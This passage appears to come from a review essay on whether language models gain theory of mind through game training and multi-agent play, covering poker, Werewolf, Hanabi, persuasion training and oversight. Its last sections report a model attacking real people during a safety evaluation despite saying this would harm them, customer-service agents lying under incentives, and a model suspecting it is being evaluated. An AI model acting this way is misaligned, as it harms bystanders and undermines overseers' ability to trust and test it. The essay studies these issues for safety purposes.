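He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, had much more success when they rewarded the model only for winning. They trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on three hidden-role games, then tested it on three others. The model first learned to imitate winning turns by stronger models. During reinforcement learning, it played each starting deal eight times, and GRPO compared the results. The initial imitation and the repeated deals may explain why their training was more stable than Zhang and colleagues'.

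The table shows results in percent against Gemma-3-27B, a larger model that was also the opponent during reinforcement learning. The last column shows how often players who had to find a hidden enemy voted for the right person in the games not used in training.

| Stage | Wins, training games | Wins, new games | Correct votes, new games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.3 | 38.6 | 38 |
| Untrained, with a strategy guide written by GPT-5 | 41.7 | 42.8 | Not reported |
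| After imitation | 56.7 | 39.7 | 47 |
| After reinforcement learning | 81.1 | 54.4 | 64 |

Correct votes rose from 38% to 64% on games the model had not practised, but this may not reflect better inference about hidden roles. The trained model controlled the whole team in these tests, and its players had learned to cooperate. In Werewolves, one villager, the Seer, secretly learns each night whether a chosen player is a werewolf. During reinforcement learning, Seers became more likely to reveal what they had found (from 35% to 63%), and villagers voted unanimously more often (from 35% to 64% of rounds). A villager can vote well by following the Seer, without working out what anyone is thinking. Players also copied earlier speeches almost word for word in 43% of cases, up from 19%.

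Reinforcement learning improved play against an unfamiliar opponent, Qwen3.8-27B, in only one of two roles. Players searching for a hidden enemy won 57.2% of their games against it, up from 40.8% before training, which means much of what they had learned still worked. Players who were hiding improved from 51.9% to 74.4% against Gemma but stayed at 37.5% against Qwen, because they had learned how to deceive Gemma in particular.

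The gains on new games were also fragile. The 54.4% win rate was the main run's peak, and it fell to 44.7% with further training. A repeat run reached 51.4% early on, then dropped to 38.1%, about the same as the untrained model. Ten runs with a lighter version of the training averaged 45.8%.

### Self-play without a belief stage

He and colleagues also tried self-play, with one model controlling both teams. After 40 updates, the model won 42.8% of the new games, but by about update 90 it was producing text until it hit the length limit, and restarting the training didn't help.

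Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, All Roles*, got further by having GPT-5 filter out unnatural or nonsensical turns. Their model played every character in Sotopia conversations and, in a separate experiment, every player in Werewolf. In Sotopia, GPT-5 judged that the model became better at showing empathy, persuading and seeking compromise. Since GPT-5 had also provided the training rewards, the model may partly have learned to produce what GPT-5 scores highly.

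In Werewolf, the trained model won about 72% of its games as the werewolf team, up from 55%. Jiang and colleagues also found that villagers who survived to the end recognised deception in 51% of cases, compared with 34% for those who were eliminated. This suggests that recognising deception is useful, but it can't show that self-play improved the skill, because it compares surviving villagers with eliminated ones rather than the model before and after training.

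The best-known experiment of this kind, *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), trained models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game, rewarding only the result. It tested whether games improve reasoning in general, and found that they do. The average score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on eight tests, mostly of mathematics and science, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Self-play worked better than training against fixed opponents, whose weaknesses the model soon learned to exploit.

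SPIRAL's reasoning in poker sometimes mentioned how an opponent had bet in earlier rounds, but Liu and colleagues did not report a theory-of-mind test. The closest result is from an unfamiliar game, Truth and Deception, in which the model's win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 49.6% to 84.0%. But its win rate in Pig Dice rose even more, from 0.2% to 99.8%. The starting model had only been pretrained, so much of the improvement probably came from learning to follow the rules. An instruction-tuned model won 75.5% of its Truth and Deception games without any self-play.

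In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) included a small version of Hanabi in self-play training to develop theory of mind, then tested the model on other games, mathematics and general knowledge. Its score on a harder version of Hanabi improved by 22.9%, but it was playing with itself, so it could have relied on a private code. A model trained only on tic-tac-toe, where nothing is hidden, also improved at the small version of Hanabi. A higher Hanabi score therefore doesn't show that a model has learned to reason about what its partner knows.

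### The missing comparison

To find out whether interaction teaches language models theory of mind, researchers would have to test the models for it before and after training, on tasks unlike the game. None of the studies here reports such a comparison.

Lyu, Xu and colleagues came closest in *GIFT* (2026). They trained two Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems and three games, separately and together, and tested them on a benchmark labelled "Social". One of the games was Who's the Spy, in which players try to identify a hidden spy.

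| Training | Social score, 1.5 billion parameters | Social score, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 75.4 |
| Mathematics only | 65.9 | 75.9 |
| Tic-tac-toe only | 64.1 | 76.4 |
| Who's the Spy only | 60.7 | 74.9 |
| Mathematics and all three games, in alternating blocks | 66.6 | 75.6 |

Lyu and colleagues found that training on Who's the Spy raised the smaller model's score by 33 points, but training on mathematics alone raised it by 38. The gain from Who's the Spy is therefore not strong evidence that a social game teaches social understanding. The smaller model had probably become better at answering test questions of any kind. The larger model's score hardly changed, and it was slightly lower after training on Who's the Spy than before.

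A decisive experiment would train three identical copies of one model for the same length of time. The first would play games in which winning depends on what other players know or wrongly believe. The second would play games in which every player can see everything, and the third would answer questions about beliefs. Before and after training, each copy would answer true- and false-belief questions from datasets without known shortcuts and play new games with unfamiliar co-players. The original model would also take these tests with a good prompt. If the first copy improved much more than the second on both kinds of test, general practice at games could not easily explain the gain.

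This would require only modest computing resources at the scale of the existing studies. Training *EpiAgent* on one game took about 40 hours on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

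## Groups of trained language models observed in interaction

Some researchers put already trained language models into games with one another and record how they behave. The models' weights stay fixed, so whatever a model learns about its co-players has to be in its context (the text it can currently see) or in notes it keeps for later. Any theory of mind the models show may still come from pretraining.

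### Notes on opponents at the poker table

Lin and Hou (2026), in *Readable Minds*, make the boldest claim that interaction itself produces theory of mind. They ran 20 sessions in which three copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 played 100 hands of Texas Hold'em poker against each other. Players in this game bet on two private cards and up to five shared ones, and win either with the best hand or by making everyone else fold. The sessions varied in whether the agents could keep a file of notes from one hand to the next and whether they received advice on poker strategy, with five sessions for each of the four combinations.

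Claude then graded the notes on a six-level scale:

- **Level 0:** nothing about a particular opponent
- **Level 1:** a frequency, such as "folds 30%"
- **Level 2:** a trait, such as "aggressive player"
- **Level 3:** a conditional prediction, such as that an opponent who stops betting is probably weak
- **Level 4:** a plan based on such a prediction
- **Level 5:** a view of what the opponent thinks of the agent

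Agents with a file usually described their opponents' traits within the first seven hands and made conditional predictions by hands 8 to 15. By hands 14 to 20, many were writing about how their opponents saw them.

Lin and Hou also sorted bluffs into two tiers: raising with a weak hand regardless of the opponent, and raising because the agent predicts that this particular opponent will fold. One agent noted that an opponent named Doyle folded when someone bet aggressively late in a hand. It later raised three times in a row with a nine and a six, and Doyle folded.

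| Notes | Strategy advice | Highest level reached (average) | Hands with first-tier bluffs | Hands with second-tier bluffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3.0 | 25.0% | 18.2% |
| Yes | No | 2.8 | 16.4% | 11.6% |
| No | Yes | 0 | 14.0% | 0% |
| No | No | 0 | 19.8% | 0% |

Lin and Hou also report that individual agents frequently reached level 5, which doesn't fit with an average maximum of 3. But their argument depends on the contrast between the upper and lower halves of the table. They conclude that memory is necessary and sufficient for this behaviour, and that the behaviour can emerge from interaction alone, without training or prompting.

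### A score of zero by design

The graders worked from the memory files. Agents in the other ten sessions had no files, as Lin and Hou later confirmed, so they could only score level 0. These agents may not have modeled their opponents, or they may have done so but had nowhere to write it down. The second tier of bluffing probably has the same problem, since a bluff counts only if it is based on a prediction, and the memory files were the obvious place to find one.

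Two checks that Lin and Hou report don't resolve this problem. OpenAI's GPT-4o regraded 127 samples and largely agreed with Claude, which shows that the two models read the notes similarly. The separation between sessions with and without notes was statistically significant at p = 0.008, the smallest value this test can give, because only two of the 252 ways to divide ten sessions into two groups of five separate the scores perfectly, one in each direction. A measure that guarantees a zero for one group will produce this value whenever the agents with files write anything about their opponents.

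A fairer test would ask every agent the same questions, such as what Doyle will do if the agent raises now. According to Lin and Hou, the agents without files had equivalent information about the game in their context, so they might have answered just as well.

The agents' instructions also differed, as those with memory were told they could write notes, while the others were told not to create or open any files. Agents without strategy advice were also told to "track opponents", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody prompted them. That instruction may not have been essential, since agents with strategy advice wrote equally sophisticated notes. Lin and Hou acknowledge the difference in file instructions and suggest adding sessions in which agents reflect on their opponents but can't keep what they write.

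Even a perfect measure of the notes would not show that the ability emerged through play, because Claude had read about poker before the games, and its notes are full of the game's jargon. A simple control would be to give a fresh copy of Claude the record of the first 20 hands and ask it to describe the players. If its description were as good as the players' own notes, Claude would already have had the ability to interpret the players' behavior, and the games would only have supplied the evidence.

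### Did the notes change how the agents played?

Lin and Hou offer several pieces of behavioural evidence against the objection that the notes had no influence on play. Agents with notes followed a standard chart for opening bets 67% of the time, compared with 79% for agents given the same strategy advice but no notes. Lin and Hou take this as a sign that the agents with notes were departing from sound general play to exploit particular opponents. But the chart is meant for tables with more players, and they acknowledge that good three-player poker is much looser, so departing from the chart could just be better poker.

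A more direct comparison used 43 cases in which an agent labeled an opponent for the first time. The agent's play then shifted by an average of 0.51 on a combined measure of raising, folding and bet size, compared with 0.27 around arbitrary points in the sessions of agents without notes. The difference is large but not significant in a rank-based test (p = 0.26). Agents with notes also varied their raising more between opponents, though the confidence interval for that difference includes zero.

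Of the 56 labels, 55.4% correctly described the direction in which an opponent differed from the rest of the table, little better than chance (p = 0.50). However, the agents used stronger language about opponents who differed more from the average (r = 0.36, p = 0.005), so they apparently had some sense of which opponents were unusual, but little sense of how those opponents differed. This may be because all the players were copies of one model and so had few lasting differences to detect.

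Chip counts can't be used to tell whether the notes were useful, because every agent in a session had the same tools. If all three players benefit equally from their notes, none of them gains chips on average. To test the notes, researchers could seat agents with notes against agents without them, or swap an agent's notes on two opponents halfway through a session, much like the belief intervention on *EpiAgent*. If the agent then bluffed the wrong player, its notes would clearly be guiding its play.

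### Coordinating without messages

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for coordination in the pattern of the agents' choices, without using written notes. Ten agents each guessed a number from 0 to 50, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They couldn't send messages, see each other's guesses or find out how many others there were.

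Suppose the target is 247. If all ten agents search the same way, they guess the same number, so their total is always a multiple of ten. They soon find that 24 each is too low and 25 each is too high, and then swing between the two. They can reach 247 only if they guess different numbers, for example if seven guess 25 and three guess 24.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. The first used a plain prompt that explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The second also gave each agent a persona, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. The third added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them.

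To measure coordination, Riedl first recorded whether each guess was above or below an equal share of the target. He then calculated how well two agents' current positions predicted their positions in the next round, and split this predictive information into four parts:

total = unique to agent 1 + unique to agent 2 + redundant + synergistic

Information is redundant if it is available from either agent, and synergistic if it is available only from both together. For example, if two agents both change direction whenever exactly one of them is too high, one agent's position alone gives no information about whether they will change, but the two positions together determine it. Riedl shuffled the rounds to estimate how much synergy would appear by chance, then measured how far the observed synergy exceeded that estimate.

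Groups in all three conditions showed more synergy than expected by chance, but the prompt to consider others did not consistently increase it. On the main pairwise test, 18% of groups with that prompt had significant synergy, compared with 37% of plain groups and 44% of groups with personas alone. A stricter version of the test reversed the order, and only the groups told to consider others passed. The prompt had a clearer effect on how well any three agents' guesses predicted the group's next error, which was above chance only in groups told to consider others. Agents in those groups also settled into more distinct and lasting roles.

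None of this significantly changed how often GPT-4.1 groups found the target. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success alone, but groups that had both did better. Riedl estimated that the prompt to consider others raised success indirectly by increasing synergy, but the evidence was borderline (p = 0.053).

He repeated the experiment with four other models. The table shows the share of groups that found the target.

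| Model | Plain | Personas | Personas and prompt to consider others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Riedl notes that the three more capable models did better in both of the other conditions than with the plain prompt. But the third condition also includes personas, so the effect of thinking about others is the difference between the last two columns. By that measure, only Llama 70B improved, by two percentage points, and the other three models did worse. Most of the benefit seems to have come from personas.

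### Coordination from habits and chance

The success of personas suggests how a group can coordinate without its agents modelling one another. When an agent has to choose between 24 and 25, a cautious character may round down and a bold one up. If seven of the ten happen to round up, the group hits 247. Randomness can have the same effect. In Riedl's preliminary experiments, groups succeeded more often when the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, was higher.

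Riedl warns against treating synergy as a sign of sophisticated cognition, since it also arises among simple reinforcement learners and in the spread of contagion. Some of his agents did write about each other, and one decided to round down because others might round up. But if all ten reasoned that way, they would all round down and fail again. Thinking about others helps in this game only if something leads the agents to different conclusions.

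Thinking about others could even stop an agent from answering. Qwen3 often got stuck when the feedback seemed contradictory, alternating between searching for the midpoint and guessing how the others had changed. In some cases it escaped by treating everyone else as constant, the same shortcut theorists use to stop the regress in formal models. Riedl eventually added a line telling Qwen3 to repeat its last guess if it had reconsidered more than once.

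### What a hint was meant to convey

In the card game Hanabi, each hint gives researchers a natural moment to ask players what they are thinking. Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-HANABI*, had 14 models play in teams of five copies and collected three statements at every hint. The player giving the hint explained its purpose and predicted how its partner would interpret it, and the partner wrote down its actual interpretation. A judge model then made two comparisons:

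- The **first-order score** is how well the partner's interpretation matched the purpose of the hint.
- The **second-order score** is how well the hinter's prediction matched the partner's interpretation.

Every model had a higher first-order score than second-order score. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, scored 87 and 68 out of 100. Models with higher scores also tended to play better, with game results correlating at 0.76 with first-order scores and 0.58 with second-order scores. Liang and colleagues conclude that understanding a partner's intention matters more than predicting the partner's interpretation.

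With only 14 models, that difference could be due to chance. More capable models may also be better at both explaining hints and playing cards, without one ability causing the other. Llama 3.3 70B is an exception to the general pattern. It had the second-highest second-order score, at 70, but averaged only 7 out of 100 in the game, while QwQ-32B scored 60 on second-order statements and 28 in the game. This is the gap between literal and functional theory of mind again, in a setting where the model predicts how its own hint will be interpreted.

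The scores also depend on the players being identical. A model can predict how its partner will read a hint by considering how it would read the hint, which works well with a copy of itself but may fail with a different partner. Since Liang and colleagues asked for the statements, the results can't show whether the models would think about their partners unprompted.

No team played well. DeepSeek-R1 had the best average score, 30 out of 100, or about 7.5 of the 25 cards. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), a later study of 17 models, found that even the best struggled to keep track of the state of the game. The same model could also change its strategy markedly when the experimenters presented the game differently. Some failures at Hanabi may therefore have more to do with tracking the game than with understanding a partner.

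### A player who wants to be voted out

The game Werewolf involves a lot of lying, but villagers can do well without much theory of mind by voting out whoever seems most suspicious. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) made this rule risky by adding a Jester, who wins if the others vote it out, in which case everyone else loses. Each game had six villagers, a doctor, two werewolves and a Jester, all played by the same model.

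A werewolf knows who its partner is, so any other suspicious player is either an innocent villager or the Jester. Voting out a villager helps the werewolves, but if they vote out the Jester, the game ends and they lose. The prompts warned players that someone who looked suspicious might be the Jester.

Across 60 games with GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, the Jester won 55%, the villagers 37% and the werewolves 8%. Werewolves played by GPT-4.1 voted the Jester out on the first day in 60 to 70% of their games. When Mittal replaced the Jester with another villager, the villagers won all 11 games, whereas they won 35% of comparable games with a Jester.

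Mittal treats the drop in the villagers' win rate from 100% to 35% when a Jester is added as a direct measure of failure to reason about three sets of goals. This overstates the case, because a third side that can win would reduce the villagers' share of wins even if everyone reasoned well. The villagers' perfect record without a Jester also reflects the weakness of the werewolves, played by the same GPT-4.1, as much as the villagers' skill.

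The players may also have had little evidence of who the Jester was. A separate model that read the transcripts identified the Jester 25% of the time, no better than guessing among four roles. But a werewolf doesn't need to be certain who the Jester is to see that helping to vote out the most suspicious player risks disaster, and GPT-4.1's werewolves kept doing it. Their votes are better evidence than a written explanation would be, because in this game following suspicion and thinking about other players' goals lead to different actions.

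### Depth of reasoning inferred from moves

GPT-5 produced the most impressive results of this kind, though it played against computer programs and not in a group. In the rock-paper-scissors experiment by Sohail and colleagues, published as a preprint in August 2026, each program reasoned at a fixed depth of zero, one or two steps, and the best reply was to reason exactly one step further. GPT-5 scored higher against programs that reasoned more deeply, while people and DeepSeek scored lower against them.

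Sohail and colleagues inferred how deeply players reasoned from their moves rather than by asking them. They wrote formulas for how players would choose if they reasoned to different depths, then looked for the formula that best fitted the actual moves. By this measure, GPT-5 usually reasoned one step beyond its opponent at all three depths, while people did so reliably only against the simplest opponent.

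This method doesn't depend on the models' ability to talk about minds, but the best-fitting formula can still fit poorly. In the same team's inspection game, the formula that best fitted DeepSeek under the ordinary prompt predicted that it would choose to work in 66% of rounds, but it did so in only 1.4%. GPT-5's best formula was much closer, though it predicted that GPT-5 would change its choice in 43% of rounds and it actually did so in 53%.

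There are other reasons for caution about the rock-paper-scissors result. The main analysis of depth left out almost half of the rounds because they gave no clear estimate of what a player believed about its opponent. GPT-5 agents that more often adapted correctly did not score reliably higher. The comparison with people was also uneven, because people faced three opponents in succession and had to remember earlier rounds, whereas each GPT-5 agent faced one opponent and had the last ten rounds in its prompt. With that record, an agent that is good at finding patterns might make many of the same choices as one that reasons about its opponent's reasoning.

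### Five scores for different things

These studies all report something that resembles theory of mind, but their scores are not interchangeable. Each has its own way of going wrong.

| Study | What the score records | What could raise it without a model of other minds |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and Hou | How sophisticated an agent's notes on opponents are | Fluent use of poker language |
| Riedl | Statistical links between agents' guesses | Different rounding habits |
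| Liang and colleagues | Agreement between partners' statements | Partners that are copies of each other |
| Mittal | Votes and wins | A simple rule against voting out the top suspect |
| Sohail and colleagues | How well moves fit a given depth of reasoning | Patterns in the opponent's recent moves |

The studies of notes and statements measure what agents write about others, and the rest infer theory of mind from what agents do. *Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) combines the two. Half of its score for reading opponents depends on whether a model plays differently against different opponents, and the other half on whether the model's reasoning mentions specific tendencies and adjusts to them. The best of seven models on this score, Grok 4, got 0.46 out of 1. Claude Opus 4.6 won by far the most chips but didn't lead on any of the nine skills measured, including this one, so winning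 at poker isn't a reliable sign of reading opponents well.

*Beyond Successful Play* (2026) goes further by testing separately whether a model can predict what an opponent will do and what it believes. The model plays 50-round matches against a program, and each side chooses one of two options per round. Because the opponent is a program, the researchers know how likely it is to choose each option and what it expects the model to choose, so they can check the model's estimates of both. A model that predicted the opponent's moves but not its expectations would have learned a habit, as the agents in the mixed pool did, rather than a belief.

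### Is memory a condition for modelling a co-player?

A model with fixed weights needs some record of its co-players' past behaviour to tell them apart, but it doesn't need a file of notes. GPT-5 adapted to its opponents with only the last ten rounds in its prompt, so in-context inference can work from a short record of raw moves. Lin and Hou's result shows that a model needs a file to keep notes, which is a much weaker claim than that it needs one to form a view of its opponents.

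Notes from earlier games are not enough to reliably improve play either. Singla and colleagues gave three models a summary of an earlier poker tournament and compared their results with those of the same models starting afresh. With the summary, GPT-5.4's result per session was about 115 chips better, while Kimi K2's was 109 worse and Claude Opus 4.6's about 43 worse. None of these differences was statistically significant, with ten sessions per comparison. They suggest that GPT-5.4 used the summary as a starting point while Kimi relied on it too heavily. Opponents' aliases stayed the same within a session but not necessarily across sessions, so old notes about a named player may have described a different opponent.

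When notes help an agent coordinate, it may be because they help it plan rather than because they describe other agents. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) found that removing the scratchpad barely changed how well Google's Gemma 4 coordinated with others (8.8% with it, 8.6% without). Gemini benefited more, apparently because it used the scratchpad to keep track of what to do next.

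Mittal's Jesters improved with similar notes. After each game, a model wrote lessons for the next Jester, and the Jester's win rate rose from 30% to 70% for DeepSeek and from 40% to 60% for Llama. GPT-4.1's fell from 70% to 60% in the first ten-game comparison but rose from 63% to 93% in a larger one with shuffled roles. This is better evidence that memory matters than the poker levels are, because Mittal counted wins instead of grading the notes. But most lessons were general tactics, such as casting suspicion on several players in quick succession. Only DeepSeek often wrote about the Jester's need to look like a werewolf without seeming to want to be caught.

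Longer memory can also make agents less willing to cooperate. *The Memory Curse* (2026) found this effect when it varied how many past rounds agents could see, from none to the last 80, in four social dilemmas. A longer record gives an agent more evidence about its co-player, but that evidence may include more old betrayals, which may make the agent less cooperative.

The content of a record may matter more than its length. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026), GPT-5.1 agents played repeated games of Avalon and wrote notes on one another after each game, once everyone's secret role had been revealed, so they could connect a player's behavior with the role that player had been hiding. Poker players often don't get this information, because an opponent who wins with a bluff doesn't have to show its cards.

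## What each route means for honesty and human oversight

In the poker games, Claude agents bluffed opponents whom their notes described as likely to fold. A good teacher uses the same kind of knowledge to explain something in terms a pupil will understand. A model of someone's beliefs can be used to deceive them or to explain something to them, so the case for teaching theory of mind depends on how AI systems use it and how well people can check that use.

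### The case for teaching it

People often ask for less than they want, or for something slightly different. Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, gives the example of a user who asks for help with a tax return. The user may want to find an adviser, fill in the form or learn how filing works. An assistant that can infer which of these they want will be more useful. It could also skip what the user already knows and explain the rest at the right level. This inference is specific to the user, unlike training on human feedback, which generalises from thousands of people.

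*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that an AI system can care about people's preferences in themselves only if it can have preferences about those preferences, which requires some theory of mind.

These benefits depend on the system guessing correctly. A user who complains about their boss probably doesn't want an assistant to send a resignation email, and such mistakes can do more harm as assistants gain the power to act. Correct guesses can also cause harm. Street points out that a model that can predict how its answers will make users feel may tell them what they like to hear. She also cites evidence that language models give less accurate answers to users who seem less able to judge those answers.

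### The case for caution

Wimmer and Perner, who devised the story of Maxi and the chocolate, saw a close link between theory of mind and deception. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains that deceiving someone on purpose means making their false belief a step in your own plan. A system that can't represent false beliefs may still say false things, but it can't set out to create a false belief. *AVCORP* (2026), by contrast, applies theory of mind to identifying and resisting deception.

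*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper et al., 2026) describes a game in which a persuader can mislead a target without lying. The persuader wants the target to choose proposal A out of three. The target knows only some of the proposals' effects and at first prefers C. It would choose B if it knew all the effects, and will choose A only if the persuader reveals two particular facts and holds back others.

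In the first experiment, the target was a program that changed its decision only in response to relevant facts. When OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, could see what the target knew and valued, it succeeded in 65% of games, compared with 22% for human persuaders. When persuaders had to find this out by asking, o3 succeeded in 6% of games, no better than chance, and people succeeded in 29%. In these games, o3 asked fewer questions than people did and revealed about twice as many facts.

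Moore and colleagues then replaced the program with people playing the same role. Even when it had to find out what they knew and valued, o3 succeeded 51% of the time, against 34% for human persuaders. With fewer than 45 games each, that lead could be due to chance, but o3's improvement from 6% is too large to be. People volunteer information that the program did not, and they respond to rhetoric. o3's 6% success rate with the program may also partly reflect difficulty with planning or with such an unhelpful conversation partner.

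Keeping theory of mind out of a language model would therefore not stop it from persuading people. It might still make the model less persuasive, which studies could test by comparing models before and after training.

### Does training make models more helpful?

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, tested whether four methods that raise scores on theory-of-mind tests also make models more useful. Two methods prompted the model, one to anticipate what might happen next and the other to take the user's perspective. The other two, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, trained the model on belief questions about stories rewritten in the first person. They tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, but could not apply reinforcement learning to GPT-4o.

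None of the methods significantly improved performance on practical tasks such as mathematics, coding and editing documents. After supervised fine-tuning, Llama's score on physics questions fell from 74.8% to 68.2%.

In conversations about mental health and emotional support, the prompts made GPT-4o somewhat better at listening and empathy. The effects of training were more mixed, especially on the score for ethical conduct:

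| Model | Mental health, overall | Mental health, ethical | Emotional support, overall | Emotional support, ethical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 7.37 | 5.85 | 7.45 | 5.92 |
| Llama, supervised fine-tuning | 7.36 | 5.58 | 7.39 | 5.77 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 7.38 | 5.50 | 7.39 | 5.52 |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 7.37 | 6.24 | 7.36 | 6.11 |
| GPT-4o, supervised fine-tuning | 7.40 | 6.47 | 7.47 | 6.25 |

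Gong and colleagues warn that theory-of-mind training can increase ethical risks. But the ethical score fell in Llama and rose in GPT-4o, with all changes statistically significant, so better theory of mind is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The study had no copy of Llama trained for equally long on unrelated material, so fine-tuning itself may have lowered Llama's score. The training methods came from Sclar's and Lu's teams, whose question sets contain shortcuts, so Llama may have learned little about minds from them.

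One hundred people also talked to the models about problems such as a job crisis and ranked their anonymous replies in each of three rounds. They showed no consistent preference for any version. The Llama model trained by reinforcement learning came first in 11% of rankings, and the Llama model without that training came first in 19%.

### Does it make them more persuasive?

The evidence on persuasion is clearer. In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to persuade another language model on controversial topics. Before each argument, the persuader received a list it had written of three objections its target might have, along with a separate small network's estimate of how strongly the target agreed with each one.

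The target rated both the claim and its opposite from 0 to 4, and these ratings gave its level of agreement:

agreement = 0.5 + (rating of the claim − rating of its opposite) / 8

For example, a target that rates the claim 1 and its opposite 3 has an agreement of 0.25. If it ends the conversation undecided, with ratings of 2 and 2, its agreement has risen by 25 percentage points.

When each side spoke three times, the untrained model shifted its targets by 11.8 points on average. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised this to 14.6, and training with the extra information raised it to 17.5. The much larger GPT-4o averaged 12.5. In a Llama model of the same size, ordinary reinforcement learning produced most of the gain, raising the average from 12.4 to 21.8, and the extra information added another 2.6 points.

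The information about the target did not help without training. Giving it to the untrained Qwen model changed the average shift from 8.4 to 8.2 points against the target used in training. Taking it away from the trained model reduced the shift from 19.2 to 14.5 points, about the level reached with ordinary reinforcement learning, so the trained persuader was using the information. The estimates of the target's attitudes probably mattered most, because a version trained with only the list of objections achieved a shift of 11.9 points, less than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

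The advantage did not hold for every target. When the Qwen model tried to persuade a Llama model, ordinary reinforcement learning worked slightly better than training with the extra information. All the targets were language models, so the results may not carry over to people.

A model can become more persuasive without becoming dishonest. The trained model more often looked for common ground and conceded points, and it relied less on emotional appeals. But its main reward was the change in the target's agreement, so a false argument that worked could receive as much reward as a true one. Han and colleagues warn that people could use such models for manipulation, and recommend telling users when an AI system is trying to persuade them and letting them opt out. In a related method from *Think Thrice Before You Speak* (2026), a model reasons about its listener's desires and beliefs before choosing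 a strategy. This method also made dialogue agents more persuasive.

### The missing study of deception

No published study appears to measure how often language models lie before and after theory-of-mind training. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* states that the risk of harm from its trained models is minimal because the team evaluated them only on reasoning benchmarks. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models before and after general post-training, but it examines how their theory of mind changes rather than how often they lie.

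Researchers have compared models before and after other kinds of training. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026), models fine-tuned to show antisocial traits told an average of 1.44 deceptive lies on a test, up from 1.03 before fine-tuning. The same design would work for theory-of-mind training, with a second copy of the model trained on unrelated questions as a control.

Such a study would need more than one measure of deception. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested customer-service agents that had an incentive to deceive, and found that how readily a model lied was distinct from how well it could lie when told to. Further training could affect the frequency and the success of lies differently. Theory-of-mind training might make a model's lies more convincing without making them more common, and a count of lies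 would miss that.

### Why the reward may matter more than the route

Direct teaching gives developers the most control, because they choose what to reward and can compare the model with a copy from before the training. A model that picks up theory of mind from text learns it from examples of people deceiving others as well as helping them, and its developers can't easily leave the ability out. When agents learn through interaction, the game they play largely determines what they use the ability for.

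The reward seems to have shaped behaviour whichever route a system took. Small agents rewarded for their own points learned to extort one another before they cooperated. Hwang and colleagues' dialogue agent learned from conversations chosen for how well both characters did, while Han and colleagues rewarded theirs for changing minds, and it became more persuasive. These systems also differ in many other ways, so a firmer test would be to teach two copies of one model with the same belief questions, then reward one for helping its partner and the other for changing its partner's mind.

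### Reading what a model believes about others

People can oversee a system more easily if they can see what it believes about them. How much they can see depends on where the system keeps its co-player model:

| Where the co-player model is | What people can read | How to test whether it guides behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Text written before each action, as in *EpiAgent* | The stated guess | Replace the guess with a random or true one |
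| Notes in a file, as in Lin and Hou's poker games | The notes and how they changed over time | Swap the notes on two opponents |
| Activity inside the network, as in agents trained only by playing | Only what researchers have trained a probe to find | Alter the encoded information |

Lin and Hou call the second kind of access "agentic interpretability". In their view, an agent's notes reveal what it believes about those around it. They contrast this with strong poker programs such as Pluribus, which store their strategies in computed tables that people can't make sense of.

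That goes too far, because a model can write one thing and act on another, as the rock-paper-scissors players did. A far more serious case occurred in July 2026, during a security evaluation at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were not real. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. These beliefs were about whether people existed, not what they thought, but they show how little a model's stated beliefs may constrain its actions.

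A belief intervention, like the one on *EpiAgent*, can show whether a written belief influences behaviour, but it can't show that the text contains everything the model believes about its co-player. When *EpiAgent* chooses an action, its prompt includes the history of the game as well as its written guess, so it could draw a second, unwritten conclusion from the history and act partly on that. Experimenters could check for this by hiding the history at this step. If the agent then played much worse, the written guess had left out something useful.

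The same kind of test would work for an assistant that keeps notes on its users. If experimenters changed "beginner" to "expert" in the notes and left the conversation unchanged, the assistant's explanations should become more technical. If the explanations didn't, reading the notes would be a poor way to find out how the assistant treats beginners.

Activations are harder to read than text, but they may contain information that a model's text conceals. In exploratory tests on the customer-service agents, information about what a customer was entitled to could remain detectable in the model's activations just before it gave a deceptive answer.

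### When the other agent is a tester

A model may also try to infer the purposes of the people testing it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

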